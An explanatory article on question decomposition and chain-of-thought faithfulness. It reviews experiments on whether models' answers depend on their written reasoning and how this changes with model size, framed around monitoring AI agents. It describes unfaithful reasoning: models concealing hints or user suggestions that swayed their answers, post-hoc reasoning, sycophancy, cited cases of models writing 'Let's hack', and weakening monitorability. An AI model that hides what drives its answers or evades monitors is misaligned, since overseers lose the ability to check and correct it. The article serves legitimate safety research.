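# Question decomposition and the faithfulness of model reasoning as models improve

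## What question decomposition is meant to fix

In question decomposition, a language model breaks a hard question into smaller ones, answers those, and builds its final answer from the results. Researchers had used it for years to raise accuracy. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, proposed another use in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023). They wanted a model's written reasoning to be a more accurate record of how the model reached its answer.

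A model's reasoning usually takes the form of a chain of thought (CoT), which is text the model writes, in one context, before it gives its answer. A context is all the input the model has as it writes the next word. An answer with no written reasoning before it is a direct answer. A model that could have given a good direct answer can write a chain of thought and not use it. Anyone who then checks that text for errors or bad intent is checking something that didn't produce the answer.

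### Why overseers read a model's reasoning

Models increasingly work as agents, running code, browsing the web and taking long series of steps without a person watching each one. Monitorability is how well an overseer can tell what a model is doing from its reasoning, actions and outputs. The UK government's AI Security Institute wants monitoring to catch plain mistakes as well as unauthorized actions and unapproved strategies (UK AISI, *Technical primer*, 2026). The monitor is often another language model. In current practice, it reviews the agent's actions, its chain of thought, or both (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

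In *Monitoring Monitorability*, monitors that read the chain of thought did better in practical settings than monitors that saw only actions. Some of the reasoning that monitors have caught is blunt. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) cites models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" while misbehaving.

Korbak and colleagues offer two explanations for why a model would write out its reasoning, necessity and propensity. Necessity comes from the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models. A transformer passes each piece of text through a fixed stack of layers, and information moves only up the stack. To use a late layer's result in an earlier layer, the model has to write it out and read it again, so a long enough series of dependent steps must pass through the text. Propensity applies to easier tasks, where the model could do everything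 inside the stack but may still tend to think out loud. Korbak and colleagues consider monitoring that depends on this tendency useful but not generally robust.

Neither explanation is guaranteed to hold for future models. Taylor and colleagues have tracked the properties that monitorability depends on in their pre-release tests of new models. In December 2026 they reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than they had expected. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) write in *Monitorability Is Trainable* that reasoning is useful to a monitor only if it "remains coupled to what the model actually does". Training a model to reason more briefly or training it against a monitor can weaken that coupling.

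### Faithfulness, reliance and disclosure

This coupling is usually called faithfulness. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to a person. In their example, a judge receives a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is persuasive but false, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

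Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that readers can't judge an explanation's faithfulness by reading it, because if they already understood the model they wouldn't need an explanation. Faithfulness is also a matter of degree, since an explanation simplifies the process it describes and somebody can always find a case where the two differ. Jacovi and Goldberg would therefore rather know how faithful a method is, for which models and on which tasks.

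Researchers can't directly compare a model's stated reasoning with its true reasoning process, so they test for properties that a faithful account should have, two of which matter here.

Reliance is how much the final answer changes when someone cuts or alters the written steps. If the answer never changes, it doesn't depend on them. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested reliance in two main ways in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They cut a chain of thought off after each sentence and asked for the answer at that point. They also put a mistake into one step, let the model continue from there, and checked whether the answer changed.

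Disclosure is whether the reasoning mentions an influence that swayed the answer. To measure it, Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, planted hints, such as a line claiming that a Stanford professor favors a particular option. They always hinted at an option the model had not picked without a hint, kept only the cases where the model switched to that option, and checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint.

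A model can pass either test and fail the other. Take a question from the 2023 experiment: "Was the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore?" The right answer is yes. Suppose someone adds that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is no, and the model switches to no. Here are two chains of thought it might have written:

- "Paramore formed in 1994. The Shins formed in 1996. So the answer is no." The first date is false, and the professor goes unmentioned, so the model fails on disclosure. But suppose the experimenter deletes this text, leaves the professor's opinion in place, and the answer goes back to yes. Then the answer did depend on the written steps, and the model passes on reliance.
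- "The professor says no, and I will go along with that." The model passes on disclosure. Delete the text, though, and the professor's opinion is still there in the question. If the model still answers no, it fails on reliance.

The first pattern appears in real data. Zaman and Srivastava took chains of thought in which three small open models had failed to mention the hint, and replaced each one with three dots. In many of their settings, more than a fifth of the answers changed. They describe much of the failure to mention hints as incompleteness, meaning that the text leaves something out but may still be part of how the model reached its answer.

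Low reliance often points to post-hoc reasoning, which a model writes after it has already reached its conclusion. Word order doesn't help in spotting it, since a chain of thought always comes before the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites recent work in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer. Lanham and colleagues noted that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful. A model might settle on yes at once because it has both bands' dates stored, and then write those dates down. The account would be true, but deleting it would not change the answer. They worried that post-hoc reasoning has more ways to be unfaithful, and that there is no strong reason to trust it.

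### Three ways to prompt for reasoning

Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared three methods, teaching the model each one through instructions and worked examples in the prompt. The Shins question shows how the methods differ.

With an ordinary chain of thought, the model reads the question and reasons step by step in any form. It might write that The Shins formed in 1996 and Paramore in 2004, and that 1996 is earlier. The experimenter then asks the model for the single most likely answer, with the question and reasoning still in its context.

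In CoT decomposition, the model still works in a single context, but it must write a subquestion and answer it before writing the next. In the published sample, it asked when The Shins formed, answered 1996, asked when Paramore formed, answered 2004, and wrote a marker to show it had finished. The original question, including any hint in it, stayed in the context throughout.

Factored decomposition splits the work across separate contexts, in three stages.

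| Stage | What the model sees, besides instructions and worked examples | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | The original question and its answer choices, and later the subanswers as they come in | Two subquestions, one about each band's founding date |
| Subquestion answering | One subquestion, alone in a fresh context | "1996" in one context, "2004" in another |
| Recomposition | The original question and its answer choices, with both subquestions and their subanswers | The final answer, yes |

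Some questions need several rounds of the first two stages. One worked example is a question about the maiden name of the wife of basketball's all-time leading scorer. The model can't write a complete subquestion about the wife until the player is identified, so its first list contains a placeholder. Once the answer "LeBron James" comes back, the model rewrites the next subquestion with that name filled in, and it continues until no more subquestions are needed. The finished pairs of subquestions and subanswers are the reasoning that an overseer can read.

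The method's middle stage is new. Radhakrishnan and colleagues told the model that whoever answered a subquestion would not see the original problem, so each subquestion had to make sense alone. At the answering stage, they told it to reply "Unknown" if it lacked the context it needed. In the Stanford professor example, a model reasoning in a single context has the professor's opinion in that context while it writes down each date. In factored decomposition, the model that supplies Paramore's founding date is not shown the opinion unless the subquestion repeats it. It is also not told which date would favor which answer.

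Radhakrishnan and colleagues therefore expected hidden influences to have less effect on the steps. They also expected the model to ignore its steps less often, because a list of subanswers usually has a clear connection to the final answer. They encouraged the model to rely on the subanswers during recomposition by telling it that they had been selected for their accuracy and that it should defer to them "on all matters".

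But the model sees the original question at both the first and last stages. It follows, as an inference rather than an experimental finding, that the model could pick its subquestions with an answer already in mind. It could also reach recomposition, recall which band is older, and answer without using the dates. Radhakrishnan and colleagues acknowledged that a model could still disregard subanswers at the last stage if they didn't fit its biases, though they expected this to be a smaller problem than biased steps. The middle stage can reveal the original question too. In another worked example, the question of whether Michael Jackson was born in the United States "decomposes" into one subquestion with identical wording. A separate context then hides the answer choices and any hint, but the model still sees the whole question.

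Factored decomposition should be tested for faithfulness, even if its design seems to guarantee it. Jacovi and Goldberg warned against relying on this kind of guarantee in 2020, when some researchers were promoting models as "inherently interpretable". They regarded that label as a claim that researchers should verify with the same tests they apply to any other method.

### Two arguments about more capable models

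A model's no-CoT ability is how much it can solve by answering directly, without chain of thought. People can draw opposite conclusions about decomposition from the prospect that this ability will grow. Both conclusions depend heavily on how the decomposition procedure is built, and to that extent both are inferences.

One argument is that decomposition becomes more useful to overseers as models become better able to answer without written reasoning. Korbak and colleagues expect that as models manage more complex reasoning internally, fewer tasks will require them to reason in text. Lanham and colleagues had already found in 2023 that larger models relied less on their written steps on most tasks. If this continues, an ordinary chain of thought will become less useful to an overseer, since nothing in the procedure makes the model use it. Factored decomposition puts visible subanswers between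 the question and the answer, and the model writes each one without seeing what it is for. An overseer can check a subanswer independently, such as Paramore's founding date, or change it and see whether the final answer changes too. In the 2023 decomposition experiment, answers depended more on subanswers than on ordinary chain-of-thought steps.

The other argument is that the same models make decomposition less viable. Decomposition can be less accurate than an ordinary chain of thought, as factored decomposition was in 2023. A subquestion lacks any context that the model leaves out when writing it, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that some went unanswered for that reason. The procedure also takes several calls to the model where one might be enough. A model that can answer directly doesn't need decomposition, so people who only want the best answer have little reason to use it. Even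 if an overseer requires it, the model sees the original question again during recomposition, and if it could have answered directly at the start, it can do so then. The subanswers would then be one more piece of text that the answer doesn't depend on, and would take more computation than the chain of thought they replaced.

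## The 2023 experiment: what decomposition gained and what it cost

Both arguments depend on one experiment, which Radhakrishnan and colleagues ran in 2023 on a single model. Its results are the starting point for any claim that decomposition is becoming more or less useful, so their reliability matters. Of the three methods in which the model writes out its reasoning, factored decomposition scored best on every faithfulness test in the final comparison but worst on accuracy.

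### The set-up

The model was a chat assistant with the same base model as Claude 1.3. It answered 300 random questions from each of four multiple-choice tasks. HotpotQA has questions that take several steps to answer, such as whether the bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members. The researchers kept only those with a yes or no answer. StrategyQA questions are also yes-or-no and break naturally into steps. The other two tasks are less obviously suited to decomposition. OpenBookQA covers elementary science, and TruthfulQA collects questions people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

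The experiment compared the three methods with two kinds of direct answering: few-shot, where the model first saw 14 example questions with answers but no reasoning, and zero-shot, where it saw no examples. The three methods used the same 14 questions, with reasoning added in the style of each method. Radhakrishnan and colleagues had first picked those questions for factored decomposition, and they kept adding to the set to fix failures they noticed, such as subquestions that made no sense alone. The choice of examples therefore probably favored factored decomposition, if it favored any method.

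The model wrote five drafts of each response, and a preference model selected the one it scored highest. This preference model had been used in the assistant's training to predict which responses people would like.

### Accuracy

Few-shot answering is the fairest baseline because the examples alone raised the accuracy of direct answers from 72.8% to 79.7%. The last column below divides factored decomposition's gain over few-shot answering by the gain from an ordinary chain of thought.

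| Task | Few-shot answering | CoT | CoT decomposition | Factored decomposition | Share of CoT's gain kept by factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 77.0 | 87.3 | 86.7 | 83.0 | 58% |
| StrategyQA | 79.0 | 87.0 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 50% |
| TruthfulQA | 74.7 | 78.7 | 77.3 | 75.3 | 15% |
| OpenBookQA | 88.0 | 91.0 | 90.3 | 85.7 | None (2.3 points below few-shot) |
| Average | 79.7 | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 | 33% |

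CoT decomposition barely lowered accuracy. Factored decomposition lowered it by 4.2 points, giving about 30% more wrong answers than ordinary CoT. It kept half or more of the benefit of reasoning on the two tasks that break naturally into steps, and little or none on the others. By these figures, the model would have done better on OpenBookQA by answering directly.

To judge how much of this is noise, we can use the standard error of an accuracy score, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n is the number of questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) applies this formula to a coding test with 164 questions, where a model that gets half of them right has a standard error of 4 points. With 300 questions and 80% accuracy, the standard error is 2.3 points. The gap between two such scores has a standard error √2 times larger, or 3.3 points. For the actual pairs in the table,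 it ranges from about 2.6 to 3.5 points.

That figure is calculated as if the two scores were independent, but they aren't, because every method answered the same questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommended comparing models question by question for this reason. Suppose CoT is right and factored decomposition wrong on 10% of the questions, and the reverse is true on 6%. The gap would be 4 points, with a paired standard error of about 2.3 points. The exact standard error depends on how often the two methods disagreed, which can't be calculated from the published percentages.

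Either way, a gap of 3 or 4 points on one task is weak evidence. The 2.3-point shortfall against few-shot answering on OpenBookQA could easily be chance. Averaging over the four tasks reduces the unpaired standard error to roughly 1.5 points. The 4.2-point shortfall against CoT is nearly three times that and appears on all four tasks, so it was probably real for this model. The 2.1-point gain over few-shot answering is much less certain. If CoT's gain was 6.3 points, factored decomposition could have kept anywhere from none of it to about four fifths.

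The transcripts suggest two reasons for some of the lost accuracy. When a subquestion went unanswered because it lacked context, the model sometimes asked it again in a form that still couldn't be answered. In other cases, the subanswers supported more than one choice, and the model picked one without explaining why.

One published sample fails in a different way. The question was when to watch out for vampires, and one choice was that vampires aren't real. The earlier subanswers were that vampires don't exist, that they are active at night, and that the moon affects them. The last subanswer, which was supposed to combine these, was "During a new moon". The model then chose "in dark places", which none of the subanswers had mentioned.

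### Cutting and corrupting the steps

To test reliance, Radhakrishnan and colleagues adapted Lanham and colleagues' two tests, cutting the reasoning short (truncation) and planting a mistake in it (corruption).

For truncation, they plotted how often the model's answer after each cut matched its answer with the full text, starting from no steps. The truncation score is the area between that curve and a 100% match, or the average share of answers that differ across all the cuts. The score was 10.8 for CoT, 11.7 for CoT decomposition and 20.5 for factored decomposition.

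In the corruption test, the model itself wrote a mistake into each piece of reasoning at three random steps, with only one step corrupted at a time. The answer changed in 9.6% of cases for CoT, 28.7% for CoT decomposition and 33.6% for factored decomposition. The order was the same on every task, and the gaps are too large for noise to be a serious concern.

The two tests differ on which part of decomposition matters. In the corruption test, factored decomposition gained 24 points over CoT, but CoT decomposition, which keeps everything in one context, gained 19 of those points. So most of that gain can't come from separate contexts. In the truncation test, factored decomposition gained nearly ten points, while CoT decomposition gained less than one. If both scores simply measured how much the model used its steps, this difference would be odd.

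A truncation score can also rise without the model using its steps more. Suppose a model knows nothing about a yes-or-no question and takes its answer entirely from a four-step text, guessing until it reaches the decisive fact. Half its guesses match its final answer. If the fact comes in the first step and the other three repeat it, the score is 6.25. If the fact comes only in the last step, the score is 43.75. The model depends completely on the text in both cases, but the first score is lower because the text repeats itself.

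Separate contexts could easily have this effect. A model that sees only one subquestion can't hint at the final conclusion early and then restate it, as it could when writing all its reasoning in one context. This explanation is inferred from the design, but it fits the scores, since CoT decomposition uses the same question-and-answer format as factored decomposition and scored about the same as CoT.

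Two checks would help. One is to compare the methods with every step deleted, since a text with no steps has nothing to repeat. The other is to measure repetition directly. Halder, Zhang and Dutta offer a way to do that in *Interpreting Chain-of-thought Reasoning via Partial Information Decomposition*, which splits the information that two consecutive steps carry about the answer into parts, including what each step adds on its own. Less repetition would still be useful to an overseer, because each subanswer would then contain something the others don't, but it wouldn't show that the model relied more on what it wrote.

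The corruption scores have a different weakness because the researchers added mistakes differently for each method. For CoT, the model had to alter whichever statement it was given, which might be a passing remark that the conclusion didn't need. For CoT decomposition, it kept the subquestion and changed the subanswer. For factored decomposition, it saw only the subquestion and was told to answer it incorrectly. A mistake in a decomposition was therefore always in the answer to a subquestion that the model had generated to help answer the main question.

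A model can also correct a corrupted step later in its CoT. In one published sample, a step was altered to say that people who see a full moon turn into wolves or werewolves. Two steps later the model wrote that nothing special happens, and it gave its original answer. That answer matched the reasoning as it stood, but the test counted this as a case where corruption made no difference. *ReFIne* (2025) describes similar behavior in newer models. The larger ones first used the corrupted numbers, then reread the problem, identified the conflict and corrected themselves. So the 9.6 for CoT combines cases where the model ignored its reasoning with cases where it fixed the reasoning and then followed it. In factored decomposition, the model answering the next subquestion isn't given the original question, so it has less opportunity to detect an error.

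The position of the answer in the text also matters. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) corrupted worked solutions to school math problems. With one small open model, errors in the last third of a solution cut accuracy by 76 points when the solution ended by stating the answer. When Garcia removed only that closing line, the same kind of error cut accuracy by just 4 points, because the model had mostly been copying the line. Models of 3 to 7 billion parameters followed a wrong closing line in 63% to 100% of cases, even when all the reasoning above it was right. A 14-billion-parameter model did so 30% of the time, and a 32-billion-parameter model about 1%.

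The CoT examples in the 2023 prompt end by stating the answer, but copying that line can't fully explain the low CoT score, because the model rewrote everything after the mistake, including the last line. Copying may explain some of the high score for factored decomposition. In the three recomposition examples that the paper prints, the last subanswer is the final answer. If the model copies that subanswer, a mistake that reaches it will change the result, whether or not the model uses the others. Radhakrishnan and colleagues didn't report the size of their model, so it's hard to say how much copying to expect.

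The prompts also differed in that only the recomposition prompt included an instruction to defer to the written steps. Some of factored decomposition's lead may come from that instruction. An experimenter could check by adding it to the other two prompts.

Even with the highest-scoring method, the model often ignored its stated reasoning. The researchers estimated that more than two thirds of the corrupted texts contained errors that should almost certainly have changed the answer. They concluded that their scores understate the model's sensitivity, since the remaining texts gave it no good reason to change its answer. But if the estimate holds for each method separately, then of the cases where the model should have changed its answer, it did so in at most about half with factored decomposition and at most about one in seven with CoT.

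OpenBookQA had the lowest corruption scores for every method, with factored decomposition scoring 23.3% there and 41.7% on HotpotQA. It was also the task where few-shot answering did best. This would fit a model relying less on its subanswers when it can answer correctly without them, but four tasks are too few to establish that. A simpler explanation is that on multiple-choice questions the model often wrote one subquestion per choice, so a mistake about one choice could leave the evidence for another intact. In a published sample from CoT decomposition, a subanswer was corrupted to read that an animal with a stink sack can't smell, which made a wrong choice look right. The subanswer supporting the model's original choice was unchanged, and the model kept that choice.

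### When the user suggests a wrong answer

The remaining tests checked for influences on the model's answer that its reasoning didn't mention. In the main one, Radhakrishnan and colleagues had the user say that a wrong choice was probably correct and add "but I'm curious to hear what you think". The table gives the resulting drop in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Task | Few-shot answering | CoT | CoT decomposition | Factored decomposition |
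|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 24.3 | 19.0 | 33.3 | 5.3 |
| StrategyQA | 26.0 | 36.7 | 40.7 | 11.7 |
| OpenBookQA | 6.3 | 14.7 | 16.0 | 8.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 9.7 | 15.0 | 26.3 | 11.7 |
| Average | 16.6 | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

(The paper's chart labels the TruthfulQA drop for CoT decomposition as 16.3, but the accuracies beside it, 77.3 and 51.0, give 26.3, and so does the average.)

With the wrong suggestion included, factored decomposition got 72.6% of the questions right, compared with 64.7% for CoT. So for someone who expects misleading input, factored decomposition improves accuracy over CoT instead of reducing it.

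Most of the advantage comes from the two yes-or-no tasks, where the drop was about 19 points smaller with factored decomposition than with CoT. On the other two tasks, it was about 5 points smaller, and few-shot answering dropped slightly less than factored decomposition, though that difference was well within noise. The researchers warned that having only two choices probably skewed the yes-or-no results. A model that loses confidence in the right answer on those tasks can only switch to the suggested one.

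CoT decomposition did worst of the three on every task. Splitting the reasoning into subquestions did not help while the suggestion stayed in the same context. Factored decomposition's advantage therefore probably comes from its separate contexts, though with that method the model was again instructed to defer to the subanswers.

Factored decomposition reduced how often the suggestion swayed the answer, but it didn't improve disclosure. The researchers never saw the reasoning mention the suggestion with any method, so an overseer reading the subanswers would have had no sign of its influence when it did sway the answer.

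A second test put the influence in the examples by arranging their choices so that the right answer was always A. The researchers then measured accuracy only on questions where A was wrong. Accuracy fell by 1.2 points with CoT and 2.8 with CoT decomposition, and rose by 2.1 with factored decomposition. For few-shot answering, the paper reports a drop of 7.1 points in the text but 4.3 in the chart, and its overall average matches the chart. The researchers saw no meaningful difference among the three reasoning methods. They attributed the rise with factored decomposition, including a 7.7-point rise on OpenBookQA alone, to noise. That 7.7-point rise is larger than the accuracy gap between CoT and factored decomposition on any single task, which is a good reason not to draw strong conclusions from those gaps.

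The researchers also ran a third test but did not count it. Users described themselves and their views before asking about philosophy, politics or language technology, and the researchers measured how often the model disagreed with the user. A model unaffected by the user's views should disagree about half the time. The model disagreed in 4.7% of answers with CoT and 14.7% with factored decomposition. But it openly discussed the user's views in its reasoning, so their influence wasn't hidden. The improvement with factored decomposition also probably came from badly written subquestions that left out those views. The same flaw could have improved results in the suggested-answer test, because a subquestion that omits information can also omit the bad suggestion.

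### One score from three tests

Radhakrishnan and colleagues put truncation, corruption and the average of the two bias tests on a scale from 0 to 1, then combined them with equal weight into one faithfulness score. Factored decomposition was best on all three, so it would rank first under any weighting.

Second place does depend on how the tests are weighted. On a scale from the worst of the three methods to the best, CoT decomposition scores about 0.30 and CoT about 0.13. That lead comes from the corruption test, without which CoT leads by about 0.19 to 0.05. CoT also leads if the bias tests get more than about 54% of the weight and the rest is split evenly between the other two. An overseer who worries mainly about hidden influences would therefore have reason to prefer ordinary CoT to CoT decomposition, despite the published ranking. The researchers said they made no claim about which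 test matters most.

### How far the results carry

They acknowledged other limits too. They had tested one model on four question-answering tasks, and it had been trained on human feedback. A model without that training might ignore its reasoning more, or less. Because they couldn't observe the model's reasoning process directly, they relied on several fairly independent tests, and they said that better tools, perhaps ones that examine a model's internal computations, could change their conclusions. They had very little confidence that the loss of accuracy would generalize, and thought that training a model specifically to decompose questions might reduce it.

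Three years later, nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on a newer model or on several sizes of the same model. The closest study is *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine models on 1,433 factual questions. The models ranged from about 7 billion parameters to GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one condition, the model received each subquestion in a separate call, without the original question. Compared with asking the original question directly, this mostly helped the small and medium models and mostly lowered the strongest models' scores by a few points.

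Madhwal and colleagues tested only the accuracy half of the 2023 experiment, and under different conditions. They supplied the subquestions themselves, after checking each set by hand, so the models couldn't lose accuracy by decomposing a question badly. The answer to the last subquestion served as the final answer, so there was no separate recomposition stage. They also didn't cut or corrupt steps or plant wrong suggestions. It is still unknown whether the faithfulness gains of 2023 would appear in a current model.

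## Measuring whether answers depend on the written steps, and the trend with model size

The 2023 decomposition scores come from one model at one size. Evidence on how reliance on an ordinary chain of thought changes with model size, which researchers have measured more widely, can help us guess whether those scores would hold for a stronger model. Early results suggested that larger models rely on it less. A study from October 2026 found that they rely on it more, on a different kind of task. Much of the conflict comes from differences in the studies' tasks and definitions of reliance.

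### Reliance on eight tasks in 2023

Lanham and colleagues started with one assistant model with 175 billion parameters. (Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size.) The model answered questions from eight multiple-choice tasks and wrote 100 chains of thought for each question. The chains averaged four sentences.

Lanham and colleagues then ran the truncation and added-mistake tests. Each score below is the average percentage of answers that changed when the text was cut or corrupted.

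| Task | Direct accuracy | Accuracy with CoT | Truncation score | Added-mistake score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 28 | 43 | 44 | 52 |
| LogiQA (logic questions from a civil service exam) | 42 | 43 | 26 | 31 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 59 | 63 | 11 | 20 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 68 | 71 | 12 | 21 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 71 | 66 | 12 | 23 |
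| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82 | 84 | 7 | 15 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 88 | 90 | 5 | 11 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96 | 96 | 2 | 7 |

The written steps mattered a great deal in algebra and hardly at all in easy science. Truncation scores tracked the model's accuracy when answering directly much more closely than the improvement from chain of thought. The score was almost always lower on tasks where direct accuracy was higher. LogiQA had the second-highest score, even though chain of thought improved accuracy on it by only about a point.

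Lanham and colleagues thought that the model might rely more on its chain of thought on tasks it does worse on without one. They also considered that AQuA and LogiQA both call for logical reasoning, so it may be more obvious on those tasks that the answer should follow from the steps.

A chain of thought might also improve answers through something other than its stated reasoning. A model might benefit from the extra computation that a long text allows, whatever the text says, but replacing the chain of thought with rows of dots didn't raise accuracy over a direct answer. A model might also encode information in its choice of words, but rewording the steps left accuracy about the same on almost every task, so encoded information seems unlikely to explain the benefit either.

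### From 13 billion to 175 billion parameters

Running both tests on every model size would have taken a lot of computing, so Lanham and colleagues compared sizes by the share of questions on which a model's answer with a chain of thought differed from its answer without one. This is the truncation test with every step removed, and it predicted the results of the fuller tests well.

On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters (13B) changed its answer more often than the 175B model did. On most tasks, the share of changed answers fell steadily between those sizes. This is inverse scaling, where a property gets worse as models get larger.

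Below 13B, the trend reversed on six of the tasks, and the 13B model changed its answer more often than smaller models did. The smaller models gained little or no accuracy from a chain of thought, and Lanham and colleagues suspected that they weren't capable enough to use one. If they are right, reliance on the chain of thought peaks when a model can reason in text and still needs to.

Addition problems can be made harder without changing the kind of reasoning they require. The models added 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers of two or three digits each. Larger models changed their answers less often on any given type of problem, and any given model changed its answers more often on harder problems. This makes the logical-reasoning explanation less convincing, since reliance on the written steps varied with difficulty even though every problem was addition.

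### What an unchanged answer shows

Samuel Bowman, an author of both 2023 papers, thought the size results supported a weaker conclusion than inverse scaling in faithfulness. In a comment on *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, the forum post that presented the papers, Bowman wrote that there was "less affirmative evidence for faithfulness" in larger models, partly for predictable reasons to do with the measure. Bowman accepted that larger models' written reasoning was post hoc in at least some sense, but the results didn't show that it misled anyone about how the model had reached its answer. Each task has one right answer, which larger models find more often, so a test that relies on mistakes is less able to detect faithfulness in them.

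High accuracy limits how often a model's direct and chain-of-thought answers can differ. Let *p* be the model's direct accuracy and *q* its accuracy with a chain of thought, both as fractions. The model must be right both times on at least *p* + *q* − 1 of the questions, and its two answers match on those, so they can differ on at most 2 − *p* − *q* of the questions. On ARC Easy, where both accuracies were 96%, the limit is 8%. Even a model that took every chain-of-thought answer straight from the written steps could score no higher than 8% on this measure. On AQuA, the accuracies were low enough that there was no limit.

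An unchanged answer therefore shows that the model could have reached it without the text, but not whether the model used the text when it was available. An overseer has reason to care about both, because a model that can reach the same answer without the text is at least able to ignore it.

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, found a different problem with small models. They repeated the comparison on three families of open models and noticed that weak models often favor one answer letter whatever the question. Such a model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought, so it appears to ignore only its reasoning when it is ignoring the question as well.

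Their correction divides the share of unchanged answers by a baseline. To get the baseline, they shuffle the answer choices, ask for a direct answer again, and count how often the model picks the same letter as before. Take two imaginary models answering questions with four choices:

| | Model that always picks A | Model that knows every answer |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer with and without CoT | 100% | 100% |
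| Same letter after shuffling | 100% | 25% |
| Corrected score (first row divided by second) | 1 | 4 |

A higher score means less evidence that the model relies on its written steps. Before the correction, the two models get the same score. After it, the first model scores 1, which means its habit of picking A fully explains its unchanged answers. The second model still picks the right answer when that answer moves, and the letter stays the same only a quarter of the time, so letter preference can't explain its consistency.

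Bentham and colleagues also tried giving the choices in one order for the direct answer and another for the chain of thought. On ARC Challenge, a Pythia model with 70 million parameters gave the same answer with and without the chain of thought 99.6% of the time when the order stayed the same, but 23.0% of the time when it changed, about the rate expected from guessing. For Llama 2 70B, the rate fell only from 76.4% to 75.2%.

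The correction greatly reduced the apparent unfaithfulness of small models, but reliance on the written steps still declined with size among capable ones. In the Llama 2 family (7B, 13B and 70B), reliance fell with size on both the original and the corrected measure. The results on addition problems were less clear. The 13B model changed its answers most on both two-digit and three-digit sums. There was no sign that harder sums moved the peak to a larger model, though three sizes may be too few to show such a shift.

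The correction also revealed that the measure closely follows accuracy. Across models and tasks, R² (the share of the variation that a straight-line relationship accounts for) between accuracy and the corrected measure was 0.74, compared with 0.025 for the original measure. Bentham and colleagues doubted that anyone could learn much about faithfulness from a measure so closely tied to accuracy. The imaginary models suggest that some of the link is built in, although this is an inference from the formula. On four-choice questions, a model that is always right must score 4 and one that guesses at random will score about 1, regardless of how either uses its reasoning.

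In their slides, Bentham and colleagues asked whether larger models are less faithful or whether current methods just can't find the evidence. To answer that, a researcher needs a task that models can't do without writing out steps, and a change to those steps whose effect the researcher can calculate exactly.

### Swapping boxes

Xin (2026) built a task like that in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*. Four boxes hold the letters A to D, and the model has to work out where the letters end up after a series of 2 to 24 swaps. The model writes the full arrangement after every swap when it uses a chain of thought, and otherwise gives only the final arrangement. There are 24 possible arrangements, so a random guess is right about 4% of the time.

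To test reliance, Xin gave the model the start of a solution with the last arrangement replaced by a wrong one, then let the model continue. In this example, the edit comes at the second swap:

| Step | True arrangement | Arrangement with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A B C D | A B C D |
| Swap boxes 1 and 2 | B A C D | B A C D |
| Swap boxes 2 and 3 | B C A D | **D C A B** (planted) |
| Swap boxes 3 and 4 | B C D A | D C B A |
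| Swap boxes 1 and 4 | A C D B | A C B D |

If a model continues from the planted line, it ends at A C B D, and Xin counts it as following the edit. If it returns to the true sequence, it ends at A C D B, and Xin calls this a repair. Any other readable arrangement is some other mistake. Ordinary question-answering tasks don't divide answers this cleanly, because nobody can say exactly what should follow from a false factual claim.

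Xin ran 1,800 problems on 25 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The 25 include eight training checkpoints and a compressed copy of another model. The table gives percentages for the versions trained to act as assistants. "Correct steps" means the model's own unedited chain was right up to the point where the edit would go.

| Model | Correct steps | Followed the edit | Followed the edit, on problems with correct steps | Direct accuracy, two swaps |
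|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 22.5 | 17.8 | 43.5 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 93.4 | 85.4 | 86.1 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 96.2 | 91.3 | 91.2 | 46.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 88.8 | 94.1 | 94.1 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3 14B | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 58.3 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 39.6 | 26.7 | 48.7 | 11.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 93.7 | 85.4 | 87.6 | 20.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.8 | 98.4 | 98.4 | 43.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 14.6 | 6.7 | 13.7 | 7.3 |
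| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4 | 28.8 | 42.7 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.2 | 72.5 | 75.8 | 27.0 |

Larger models followed the edit more often in all three families. In Qwen3, the rate rose from 16–18% at 0.6B parameters to 97–100% at 14B, counting both the assistants and the base models (versions without the later assistant training). An S-shaped curve with its midpoint at about 1 billion parameters fits the Qwen3 results fairly well. Xin called a model capable if its steps were correct up to the edit at least half the time. On problems with four or more swaps, no capable model did better than chance without writing out the steps.

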